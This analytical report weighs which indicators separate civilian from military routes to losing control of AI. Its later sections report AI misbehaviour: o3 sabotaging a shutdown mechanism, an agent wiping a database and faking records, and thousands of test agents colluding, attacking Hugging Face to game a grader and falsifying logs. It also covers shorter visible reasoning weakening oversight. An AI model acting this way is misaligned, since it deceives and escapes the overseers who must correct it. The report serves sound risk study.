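An analyst who thinks shared evidence is worthless may never look for it. In *Zero-sum reasoning in information selection*, Pilditch, Liefgreen and Lagnado (2019) gave 178 people four scenarios each, such as a suspected brain tumour and a cyberattack. In each scenario, people chose between two tests for a target explanation. One test could also come back positive because of a named rival explanation. The other had no named rival but could still give false positives. Of the 712 choices, 54% were for the test with no named rival and 35% for the test with one. In the remaining 11%, people thought the tests equally good.

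Avoiding the shared test was often a mistake. In one set of numbers, the target and its rival each had a 10% chance of being true. The shared test was positive 80% of the time if either was true and 1% of the time if both were false. For half of the participants, the other test detected the target equally well but gave a false positive 20% of the time. A positive result on the shared test raises the probability of the target from 10% to about 50%, compared with about 31% for the other test. Because the named rival is rare, it causes fewer false alarms than the other test's unnamed causes, even though it looks like a serious flaw.

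Across both versions of that set, 23% of people chose the shared test, although it was the better choice in 67% of cases when calculated from their own starting probabilities. Pilditch and colleagues also measured how much information people passed up. The average was 0.045, on a scale where the shared test provided between 0.06 and 0.27.

But sometimes people are right to avoid shared evidence. When the target and the rival each had a 50% chance of being true, the test that avoided shared evidence was calculated to be better in 96% of cases, but only 59% of people chose it. A rival that common produces so many positive results on the shared test that a positive result is only weak evidence for the target. Likewise, an AI indicator is less useful if ordinary commercial success would often produce it.

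### The particle in the coat pocket

In *Competing Causes*, Lagnado (2021) argues that legal experts commit the fallacy too. The best-known example is the case of Barry George, who was convicted in 2001 of murdering the television presenter Jill Dando. Part of the evidence was a single particle of firearm residue found in his coat pocket about a year after the shooting. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in *George v R* (2007) after scientists testified that the evidence was neutral, because the particle was no more likely to have come from a gun he had fired than from some other source. George went free after a retrial.

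Fenton, Berger and colleagues (2013), in *When ‘neutral’ evidence still has probative value*, point out that a likelihood ratio of 1 makes evidence neutral only if one hypothesis is the negation of the other. Firing a gun and picking up residue elsewhere are not such a pair, because a man might do both or neither. If firing has a 1 in 100 chance of leaving a particle, and contamination independently has the same chance, then a man who fired has about a 2 in 100 chance of carrying a particle, compared with 1 in 100 for a man who did not. The particle would be weak evidence that he fired, even though firing and contamination are equally likely to leave one.

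The judgment also records a comparison without this flaw. One scientist put the chance of finding one or a few particles at 1 in 100, whether or not George was the man who shot Dando. Exactly one of those hypotheses must be true, so on these figures the particle was neutral evidence. The judges had good reason to quash the conviction on either comparison, because the jury had heard expert evidence suggesting that the particle probably came from his gun.

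Anyone who calls an AI indicator neutral should state which hypotheses they are comparing. In the four-hypothesis example, the signal has a likelihood ratio of 1 between military-only and civilian-only. But the ratio is about 1.6 between the arms-race pathway and all the worlds without it, because people keep control in most of those worlds.

### Explaining away

Schupbach and Glass (2017) argue in *Hypothesis Competition beyond Mutual Exclusivity* that two hypotheses may compete to explain the same evidence even when both can be true. Once we confirm one cause of a signal, the signal supports the other cause less. This is called explaining away.

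*Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an island where several types of mosquito carry a fever. If a woman has the fever, each type becomes more likely to have bitten her. If a test then shows that an infected Reb mosquito bit her, that accounts for the fever, and the probability that a Mar mosquito bit her falls back towards its starting value. If the test rules out a Reb bite, a Mar bite becomes even more likely.

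The numbers from the four-hypothesis example show the same pattern for the arms-race pathway:

| What the analyst knows about the civilian pathway | Arms-race pathway before the signal | Arms-race pathway after the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing certain | 15% | 22% |
| It is false | 13% | 24% |
| It is true | 20% | 20% |

If the civilian pathway is certain, the signal doesn't change the probability of the arms-race pathway, because its likelihood is 0.8 with or without an arms race. If the signal were more likely when both pathways were true, say 0.95, it would still raise the probability of the arms-race pathway from 20% to 23%.

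The table also shows that confirming the civilian pathway raises the probability of the arms-race pathway from 15% to 20% before any signal appears, because the two pathways in the example are more likely to occur together than by chance. Cruz and colleagues note that such a link can weaken or even reverse explaining away. If Reb and Mar mosquitoes rarely bite but almost always bite together, proof of a Reb bite makes a Mar bite more likely. A link between the AI pathways is plausible because the published scenarios overlap so much, and proof of one pathway would be a poor reason to stop worrying about the other.

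Nobody can confirm either pathway until people have lost control, but analysts can often find out what caused a particular signal. If business customers fill a new data centre, their demand explains why it exists, so there is little reason to suspect a secret military programme behind it.

People explain away less reliably than the theory requires. Cruz and colleagues asked 37 people how learning whether one type of mosquito had bitten should change the probability of a bite from another. When a fever was certain and the first type had bitten, people correctly answered that the probability should fall only about 35% of the time, roughly what guessing would produce. When the first type had not bitten, they correctly answered that it should rise 66% of the time. The correct fall was about 4 percentage points and the correct rise about 16, so people may have overlooked the smaller change.

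Language models make a different mistake. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave more than 20 models, including the now outdated Gemini 2.5 Pro, causal questions that 48 students had answered in an earlier study. When one cause of an effect was known to be present, most models lowered their estimate of another cause more than the students did, but they allowed less for causes that the question did not mention. A model that allows too little for unmentioned causes could underestimate how often a signal appears when humans keep control of AI, and so exaggerate the danger.

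### Where to look and how worried to be

A signal that can't show where to look may still help in deciding how worried to be. Heuer's book, published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, notes that many signs of an impending attack also fit a bluff meant to exert diplomatic pressure. A troop build-up at a border may not show which of the two a government is planning, but it is less likely if the government is planning neither. A neighbouring country therefore has reason to raise its guard before it knows whether the build-up is a bluff.

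For AI, the analyst should therefore write down two ratios for each signal, one comparing the civilian pathway with the military one and the other comparing losing control with keeping it. In the main example, the first ratio is 1, which gives no reason to move money between overseeing automated offices and inspecting military AI. The second is 2, which may justify spending more on both, and on precautions that help with either pathway, such as limiting what an AI system has permission to do.

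## Growth in computing capacity and AI spending

Technology companies are building data centres for AI at a record pace. Total capacity and spending give little evidence of whether a loss of control would come by a civilian or a military route, because ordinary commercial demand alone could account for most of the construction. It is more useful to know who owns the computing power, who pays for it and what they use it for.

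### How large the buildout is

The research group Epoch AI estimates chip sales from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. It finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024.

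In November 2026 the largest AI data centre was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for computing, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had about 946 megawatts. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824 megawatts, slightly more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. These estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

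Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 as a whole, and *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) says the total is likely to reach a trillion dollars in 2027. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion.

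The AI labs' revenue is much smaller, but it is growing fast. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and Anthropic took in about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The two companies count some sales differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

China has much less computing power than the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

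### Why both pathways predict this growth

Computing capacity grows on both the civilian-delegation and arms-race pathways. AI systems that take over people's work run on chips, so capacity has to grow as firms delegate more. In an arms race, a country with more chips can train better systems and run more of them. China falls behind in *AI 2027* because it has fewer chips.

CFG's scenarios overlap in the same way. In "Big AI", a few companies sell AI agents to businesses and households, and an AI system's capability depends mainly on access to computing power. The exception is "Plateau", in which AI runs out of good training data and stops improving much. Private funding for new training sites then disappears, and talk of an arms race fades because defence analysts no longer expect AI to give anyone a decisive edge. Continued growth is therefore evidence against a stall, which would prevent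 both the civilian and the military route to loss of control.

Even that evidence comes late, because the largest data centres of mid-2026 also exist in "Plateau", where companies had funded them before the downturn. Spending in 2027 and 2028 is a better test of whether AI is stalling than anything companies have built so far.

The same chips can run a company's coding agents or search satellite images for missile launchers, so their presence is weak evidence of whether their use is civilian or military. Their users can also change quickly. SpaceX's AI division used Colossus 1 for its own models until it agreed in 2026 to rent the whole site to a competitor, Anthropic. Satellite photographs of the building would not have shown the change.

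Commercial motives could also explain most of the building of computing capacity. Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026) reports that customers who pay by usage provided 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the five labs with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Much of Meta's share, for instance, went to choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

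By a rough calculation, little of the growth depends on armed forces. The Pentagon has requested $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems in fiscal year 2027, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. If all of that were meant for data centres, on top of what the four big technology firms spend, and Congress refused to fund it, the combined total would be about 7% smaller. The four firms would make up the difference in about seven weeks at their current growth rate.

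### The case that it is an arms race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a military reading of the growth in computing capacity and AI spending in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AI could match human researchers by 2027 and that superintelligence would soon afterwards give whoever had it a decisive military advantage. He therefore expected the American government to start its own AI project in 2027 or 2028. On this view, private data centres are the first stage of a national effort, whatever their owners intend, because the government can take charge of them once it sees what is at stake.

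Some of his forecasts have proved accurate or even too low. Investment has exceeded his projections. He also outlined a path to $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026, which looked far too high in the spring. By late August, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $105 billion a year at their current rate, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). There was still no formal government project by the middle of the year, but his deadline for one has not passed.

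Aschenbrenner's accurate forecast of AI spending lends little support to the military part of his argument. He also predicted rapidly growing commercial revenue, and companies that expected such revenue would build data centres whether or not a state project followed. His prediction of a state project is the one that would distinguish a military route from a civilian one.

He also wrongly expected freely downloadable models to fall well behind closed ones, so that a country in an arms race could keep its lead by guarding its secrets. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best downloadable models trail the leading closed models by only six to seven months in hacking ability. If a rival can download a nearly equal system half a year later, a government gains less by securing its own labs, though it may still gain something because the rival needs chips to run that system on a large scale.

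Export controls are better evidence of military rivalry. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, citing their military uses. But a government could also restrict sales because it feared losing an important industry, so the controls are consistent with a world in which the danger comes from civilian delegation to AI.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has behaved as if chips were about to decide a war. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. China's government then discouraged and delayed the purchases, apparently to protect Huawei. Some buyers in China do want more chips than the rules allow. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this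 consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but nobody can tell from the trade figures whether the buyers were companies or the army.

A likelihood ratio between about 1.2 and 2 in favour of the arms-race pathway seems reasonable for the export controls. They also began years ago, so most people have already counted them in their prior odds.

Officials' talk of a race deserves less weight. The White House called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*, but much of the plan was about faster permits for data centres and wider use of AI in business and government, which would speed up civilian delegation. Such talk is also easy and helps departments win budgets. Executives sound different when they report results to shareholders. Fitzgerald counts how often they mention "superintelligence" on these occasions, and the latest count was zero for both Amazon and Google. This is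 also weak evidence, since executives would stress customers to shareholders under either pathway.

### What the defence budget shows

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind its first policy on autonomous weapons, disputes that there is an arms race in AI spending. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI at roughly 1% of the American defence budget. He thinks armed forces compete over adoption instead. With tanks and aeroplanes, learning how best to use them mattered more than having them first, and he expects the same of AI.

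The 1% figure will need revising if Congress grants the current budget request. The Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, has requested $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027, about 42% more than the year before. The amounts below for drones and other autonomous systems come from the department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), and those for AI come from MeriTalk.

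| Requested for | Amount | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| AI and joint command and control | $58.5 billion | 4.0% |
| – of this, a "sovereign AI arsenal" | $46 billion | 3.2% |
| – of this, everything else | $12.5 billion | 0.9% |
| Drones and defences against them | $53.6 billion | 3.7% |
| Other autonomous and remotely operated systems | $20.6 billion | 1.4% |

AI's share would be about four times what Scharre said, but nearly all of the increase comes from one item, the "sovereign AI arsenal". Without it, the share is still about 1%. That item also covers several years of work, so the annual amount will be lower. $46 billion is also modest by the industry's standards. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would spend $46 billion in about 14 months.

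Other published figures cover parts of the request. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) gives $29.5 billion for supercomputing. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* describes a new programme that had no funding in either of the previous two years. These amounts may overlap with each other and with the $46 billion, so adding them could count the same money twice.

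The request for drones has grown even faster. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops drones and autonomous systems, received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, according to DroneXL (2026). The Pentagon now wants $54.6 billion for it, about 240 times as much. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that most of this would come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy" that depends on this procedure. The group would therefore lose most of its proposed increase if the bill failed.

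Such a large request is more likely under the arms-race pathway, but drones are a poor measure of AI. Scharre notes that people still steer most of the drones in Ukraine by remote control. A military that has watched that war has good reason to buy many drones, and it can do so without letting machines make any decisions.

Scharre's argument about adoption also makes a small military AI budget less reassuring. In the same interview, he warns that fighting may become too fast for people to follow within several decades, and that armies may feel forced to automate because their rivals have. They could do this cheaply. Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on drone boats that sank or damaged warships worth hundreds of millions. Software costs even less to copy, so an army could lose control of its weapons while spending 1% of its budget on AI.

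For China, nobody can do this calculation outside the government, which publishes a total for defence spending but no breakdown showing how much goes to AI.

### Narrower indicators that could separate the pathways

#### The defence share of spending

An analyst could calculate the Pentagon's AI budget as a share of that budget plus the four technology firms' capital spending. Scharre's 1% of a budget of about $1 trillion is $10 billion, or a share of about 1.4% for 2026. If Congress grants the full $58.5 billion and the four firms spend $1 trillion, the share for 2027 will be 5.5%. The rise of about four percentage points would fall just short of the five-point threshold suggested earlier.

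The 2027 share depends heavily on what counts as AI spending and how multi-year money is allocated. Spreading the $46 billion evenly over five years reduces the share to about 2%, while counting drones and other autonomous systems raises it to about 12%. Both rules have to be set before the analyst sees the figures, because choosing them afterward can produce very different answers. The Pentagon's comptroller publishes the budget documents, and the companies report their spending every quarter.

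Defence's share of AI spending should rise under the arms-race pathway and stay flat or fall under the civilian pathway, as commercial spending outgrows defence spending. But it could also rise under the civilian pathway, because governments rearm for many reasons.

#### Government and classified data centres

Private companies own nearly all the computing power that researchers can see. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's list, the largest data centre has belonged at different times to SpaceX's AI division, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. A government site among the ten largest would clearly break this pattern, and is much more likely on the arms-race pathway.

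Satellite images and building permits could reveal a secret AI data centre, but a government could also keep one hidden. Epoch AI's map of data centres covers only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Chip sales provide a second check, since a secret data centre needs chips that someone has sold. But most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, or 8% of the total sold, so a secret project of that size could fall within the margin of error.

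The civilian and military pathways are even harder to tell apart in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which draws on a database of large computing clusters, lists its Chinese data as a limitation and notes that Chinese owners may have become more secretive. Finding no government site there is therefore only mild evidence for the civilian pathway.

#### The share of computing used for defence work

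The military share of AI computing and spending comes closest to measuring how the two pathways differ, and it is the hardest indicator to measure. Epoch AI's database of chip users estimates how much computing power each leading lab rents or uses, but not what the lab's customers do with it. Company accounts could help if they reported defence revenue separately, as could the published value of defence contracts with individual labs, but neither would show classified work.

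A threshold of 10% of American AI computing in military use by the end of 2028 would be far above what current budgets could pay for. On the civilian pathway, there is little reason to expect armed forces to reach it unless commercial demand collapses and leaves them with a large share of a smaller total.

#### Building that continues when commercial returns fall

If customers stop paying for AI, companies that build only for them should cut back, while a government that believes its security depends on AI would want the building to continue. Current figures seem at first to show pressure to cut back. *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that five technology giants spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated. In a November survey, 52% of fund managers expected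 at least one of the big AI spenders to announce a cut within six months. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft also lost almost $900 billion in combined market value after their quarterly results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the *Financial Times*.

Investors have become nervous, but customers are still buying. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue each grew by nearly half in one quarter. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies, and none planned to cut their AI budget. The test starts only if AI revenue falls for a sustained period, such as a year.

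Even then, companies might keep building because they expected demand to recover or feared losing their place to a competitor. Amazon's chief executive already calls AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and says the company can fund its plans. The indicator works better if it also requires government money to replace the missing revenue. The Pentagon could provide that money through its Office of Strategic Capital, which is authorised to lend up to $200 billion to projects that matter for national defence. The Pentagon also wants $1 billion for a fund that could invest in AI hardware.

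#### How much each indicator could move the odds

The likelihoods below are rough judgements about what an analyst would observe by the end of 2028. Each ratio is given as a range, from the combination of likelihoods least favourable to the arms-race pathway to the most favourable.

| Indicator | Likelihood if military | Likelihood if civilian | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power sold grows at least 1.5-fold a year | 0.75–0.85 | 0.7–0.8 | 0.9–1.2 |
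| Defence share of AI spending rises by five points | 0.5–0.7 | 0.2–0.35 | 1.4–3.5 |
| A known government or classified site is among the ten largest | 0.3–0.5 | 0.05–0.15 | 2–10 |
| Defence work visibly uses 10% of American AI computing | 0.3–0.5 | 0.05–0.1 | 3–10 |
| Government money keeps building going through a year of falling AI revenue (if revenue falls) | 0.3–0.5 | 0.1–0.25 | 1.2–5 |

Continued growth in total computing power is slightly more likely under the arms-race pathway than the civilian one, because a government might keep building after private investors had lost patience. Epoch AI points out that spending on AI is already near $1 trillion a year and cannot keep doubling unless AI transforms the economy, so neither pathway guarantees rapid growth. The likelihood ratio for losing control versus keeping it is a little higher, at perhaps 1 to 1.4, because a stall in growth is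 one way people might keep control. Someone who already believes that AI is advancing quickly has taken most of this evidence into account.

Of the three narrower indicators that can be tested without a fall in revenue, the defence share has the lowest ratio, because rearmament can raise it without any loss of human control. A large government data centre is stronger evidence, since companies can meet commercial demand without one. If no such site appears, the ratio is about 0.5 to 0.8, which slightly favours the civilian pathway. The last indicator has a wide range because governments also rescue industries to save jobs and banks, as they might if the AI boom ended in a crash.

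If the Pentagon began a large AI project, the defence share, government data centres and defence use of computing would probably rise together, so an analyst cannot simply multiply their ratios.

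## Jumps in AI capability

Companies that buy more computing power expect better models, and so far they have got them. Each jump in ability makes both the civilian and the military pathway more plausible. A firm can hand a whole project to a model that works for hours without help, and a military staff can hand it a supply plan. In either setting, longer unaided work also leaves fewer natural points for a person to check what the model has done.

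### How much models can do alone

The best-known measure comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work without help, uses over a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and computer security. It times skilled professionals on most of them, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

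A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model works, since models usually finish several times faster than people. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

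This measure is running out of hard tasks. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned the same day that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. In January METR (2026) noted that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to read and operate a computer screen. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real jobs because a computer has to be able to grade them. Offices and military headquarters both have much untidy work, so this limit slows delegation in both.

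OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses figures from real work to estimate that, in October 2026, the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

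Some of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). People still supply most of the ideas. Researchers credited people with every central idea in the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, researchers developed some of the ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent.

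Faster research is consistent with both routes. It fits the military route in *AI 2027*, where a company's AI takes over its research before the government steps in, but it also fits a civilian route in which employees hand over more of their work to AI every month. Observers can distinguish the two only later, when it becomes clear who uses the resulting models and for what.

Another recent gain makes models harder to supervise. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes when it cannot write out its reasoning first. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected such horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Supervisors often read a model's written reasoning to see what it is trying to do, so they can see less when the model needs to write less. This is a reason to worry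 more about loss of control, and it applies equally to civilian and military uses.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user tells it to. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, came out only two months earlier. In one test, Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in Firefox into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The British government's AI Security Institute also found a clear improvement, especially in simulated attacks with many steps, but added in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that AI hacking skills were already improving rapidly.

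Anthropic did not train the model specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at fixing flaws. Because hacking ability comes with programming skill, which businesses want anyway, this jump is nearly as likely under the civilian pathway as under the arms-race one. It would favour the arms-race pathway if hacking ability appeared only when someone set out to build a weapon. According to an Anthropic risk report, the company's staff used the model heavily for ordinary work such as coding and generating data.

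Many observers nevertheless saw the model as a step towards conflict between states. Krishnan (2026) wrote about it in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* after six months of research tracing Chinese state hacking of American infrastructure. Small Wars Journal (2026) expected cyber conflict to change from separate break-ins to a continuous search for flaws, which would affect military units in the field. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk.

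They had some basis for this. Just Security reports that in 2025 Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 organisations, with only a few successes. But Claude Code is a commercial programming tool, and the case shows that states will use whatever capable models they can get. We should expect that even if the greater danger lies in civilian delegation.

How Anthropic handled access is more informative than the jump itself. It first gave the model to organisations that could use it to secure their software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among them, along with more than 40 others. Anthropic provided $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. Carlini and colleagues explain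 that defenders needed time to fix the most important systems before similar models became widely available.

In CFG's "Arms race" scenario, almost the same capability leads to a secret government project. Anthropic instead published its results and reported flaws to the people who could fix them. A government planning to attack its rivals would want to keep some of those flaws secret, because fixing widely used software also protects the rivals' computers.

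Still, a country in an arms race also needs to protect its banks and cloud companies, so helping defenders first is not very surprising under the military pathway. Tech Diplomacy Now's *Anthropic's latest model, Mythos, Prompts Federal Review* (2026) lists a Bloomberg report from 30 April that the National Security Agency was testing Mythos to find flaws in Microsoft's technology. The agency both protects American government systems and spies on foreign ones, so the test could have served either purpose.

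Access soon widened when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026, with filters that pass hacking requests to a weaker model. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version again described one model in two forms with different safeguards. So a company that withholds a dangerous skill from the public is not necessarily reserving it for the state.

A reasonable probability that private defenders get access first is 0.4–0.6 under the arms-race pathway and 0.6–0.8 under the civilian one, so the likelihood ratio of arms-race to civilian is between 0.5 and 1. With the earlier military-to-civilian odds of 1:2, the military share would be between 20% and 33%, so the handling of Mythos mildly favours the civilian pathway at most.

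### When models misbehave

Misbehaviour by AI models matters for both pathways because either could end with systems that resist correction. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, adapt a method that American analysts developed in the Cold War to warn of missile launches and troop movements. They list seven kinds of behaviour to watch for:

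- scheming, or secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend
- manipulation of people or coordination with other AI systems to get around human control
- deception
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown
- unauthorised resource acquisition, such as gaining access to forbidden networks
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns an aim that matches the intended one only in training
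- drift, in which good behaviour gradually decays after release

Six warning levels show how far the behaviour has spread. At level 0 nobody has observed it, and at level 1 it appears only in research and controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across several uses. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, several of the behaviours together, or systems that actively undermine safety measures. At level 5 the means of control have failed and the harm is large. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level.

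The seven behaviours can help an analyst judge how likely people are to lose control of AI, but they give little indication of whether that would happen in a civilian or a military setting. Cold War analysts knew whose missiles they were watching, but deception is the same warning sign whether a model deceives a military supply officer or an accountant.

Most of the known cases come from companies and laboratories. The coding system that wiped a company's database, for example, also created over 4,000 fake user records. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Researchers can test commercial models, and armed forces rarely publish their failures, so these cases should not count as evidence for the civilian pathway. Testers also choose the setting. Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) describes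 Mythos running a simulated business as a ruthless executive and threatening to cut off a competitor's supplies. It might have behaved just as ruthlessly in a simulated war.

### The OpenAI agents incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skill of tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because of a mistake, many of the agents had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to fool the grading program. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked, rather than to steal answers. Some also falsified parts of the records of their actions.

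The agents showed at least three of the seven behaviours: deception, unauthorised resource acquisition and coordination with other AI systems to escape human control. These behaviours and the attempts at concealment fit level 4. But the agents were in a company's test, which is typical of level 1, although their attack reached a real company outside the test. The warning levels distinguish tests from real use, but not civilian from military use.

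Months before the incident, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argued in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that policymakers should not view Mythos only as a tool that criminals or hostile states might misuse. The incident supports their argument, since no person ordered the attack on Hugging Face. But it does little to distinguish a civilian route to loss of control from a military one. The agents were hacking, a skill armies want, but a commercial lab was running the test and has its own reasons to measure a dangerous skill. Agents working for a defence ministry could have responded the same way to an impossible task and an automatic grader.

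The incident is stronger evidence about whether people will lose control of AI at all than about whether the route would be civilian or military. One of the investigators, writing for the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last. A likelihood ratio between 1.2 and 2 in favour of losing control over keeping it seems reasonable. It should not be much higher, because a warning also gives people a chance to fix the problem.

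OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training while it improved security and monitoring, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports. It then built a test based on the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in its public version, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI told customers that they could delegate to Astra with greater confidence.

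OpenAI's researchers were also delegating more. The median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. This fits the civilian pathway, in which an accident followed by a repair does not reduce delegation. But commanders might also trust a military system more after engineers had fixed a serious fault. The incident is a weak test of Barak's objection that voters would stop harmful delegation, because it did not hurt most voters.

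### Narrower signals of military use

**Gains confined to military tasks.** Commercial demand would be a poor explanation for a model that was the best in the world at planning air strikes but mediocre at office work. Hacking does not count as a military task here, because it improves along with ordinary programming. Such gains would be hard to detect, since armed forces have little reason to publish their test results. A specialised model could also be a modest product for a small market, so the analyst should count it only if it clearly beats the best general models at the military task.

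**Models reserved for the state.** Labs adapt models for many kinds of customer, so a special government edition is weak evidence. It would be much stronger evidence if a lab gave its most capable model only to military and intelligence agencies for at least six months. Epoch AI estimates that the best downloadable models take about that long to catch up in hacking. The government might keep such an arrangement secret, but one visible sign would be that the lab's computing power kept growing while its public models stopped improving.

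The analyst can measure the gap between ability and permission in each sector by dividing the length of the longest task a model can do by the length of the longest task people there let it finish before someone checks. Suppose models can do 16-hour tasks, companies allow 8-hour tasks, and military staffs allow 1-hour tasks. The gap is then a factor of 2 in business and 16 in the military. If models later manage 32-hour tasks, companies allow 16-hour tasks, and military staffs allow 8-hour tasks, the business gap is still 2 but the military gap has shrunk to 4.

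This comparison can separate the pathways, which task length alone cannot do, because it removes the effect of the general rise in capability. Data on the autonomy that users grant to agents could supply the business figure, but military figures will be much harder to get. Armed forces that start far behind may also catch up without any arms race. The tasks compared also have to carry similar stakes, because a headquarters may let a model summarise reports all night without letting it choose targets.

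The table gives rough likelihoods for the broad signals and for these narrower versions. The likelihoods for events in 2026 were estimated after the fact, so hindsight may have affected them. The others refer to what an analyst would observe by the end of 2028.

| Signal | Likelihood if military | Likelihood if civilian | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models do longer and longer tasks unaided | 0.85–0.95 | 0.85–0.95 | 0.9–1.1 |
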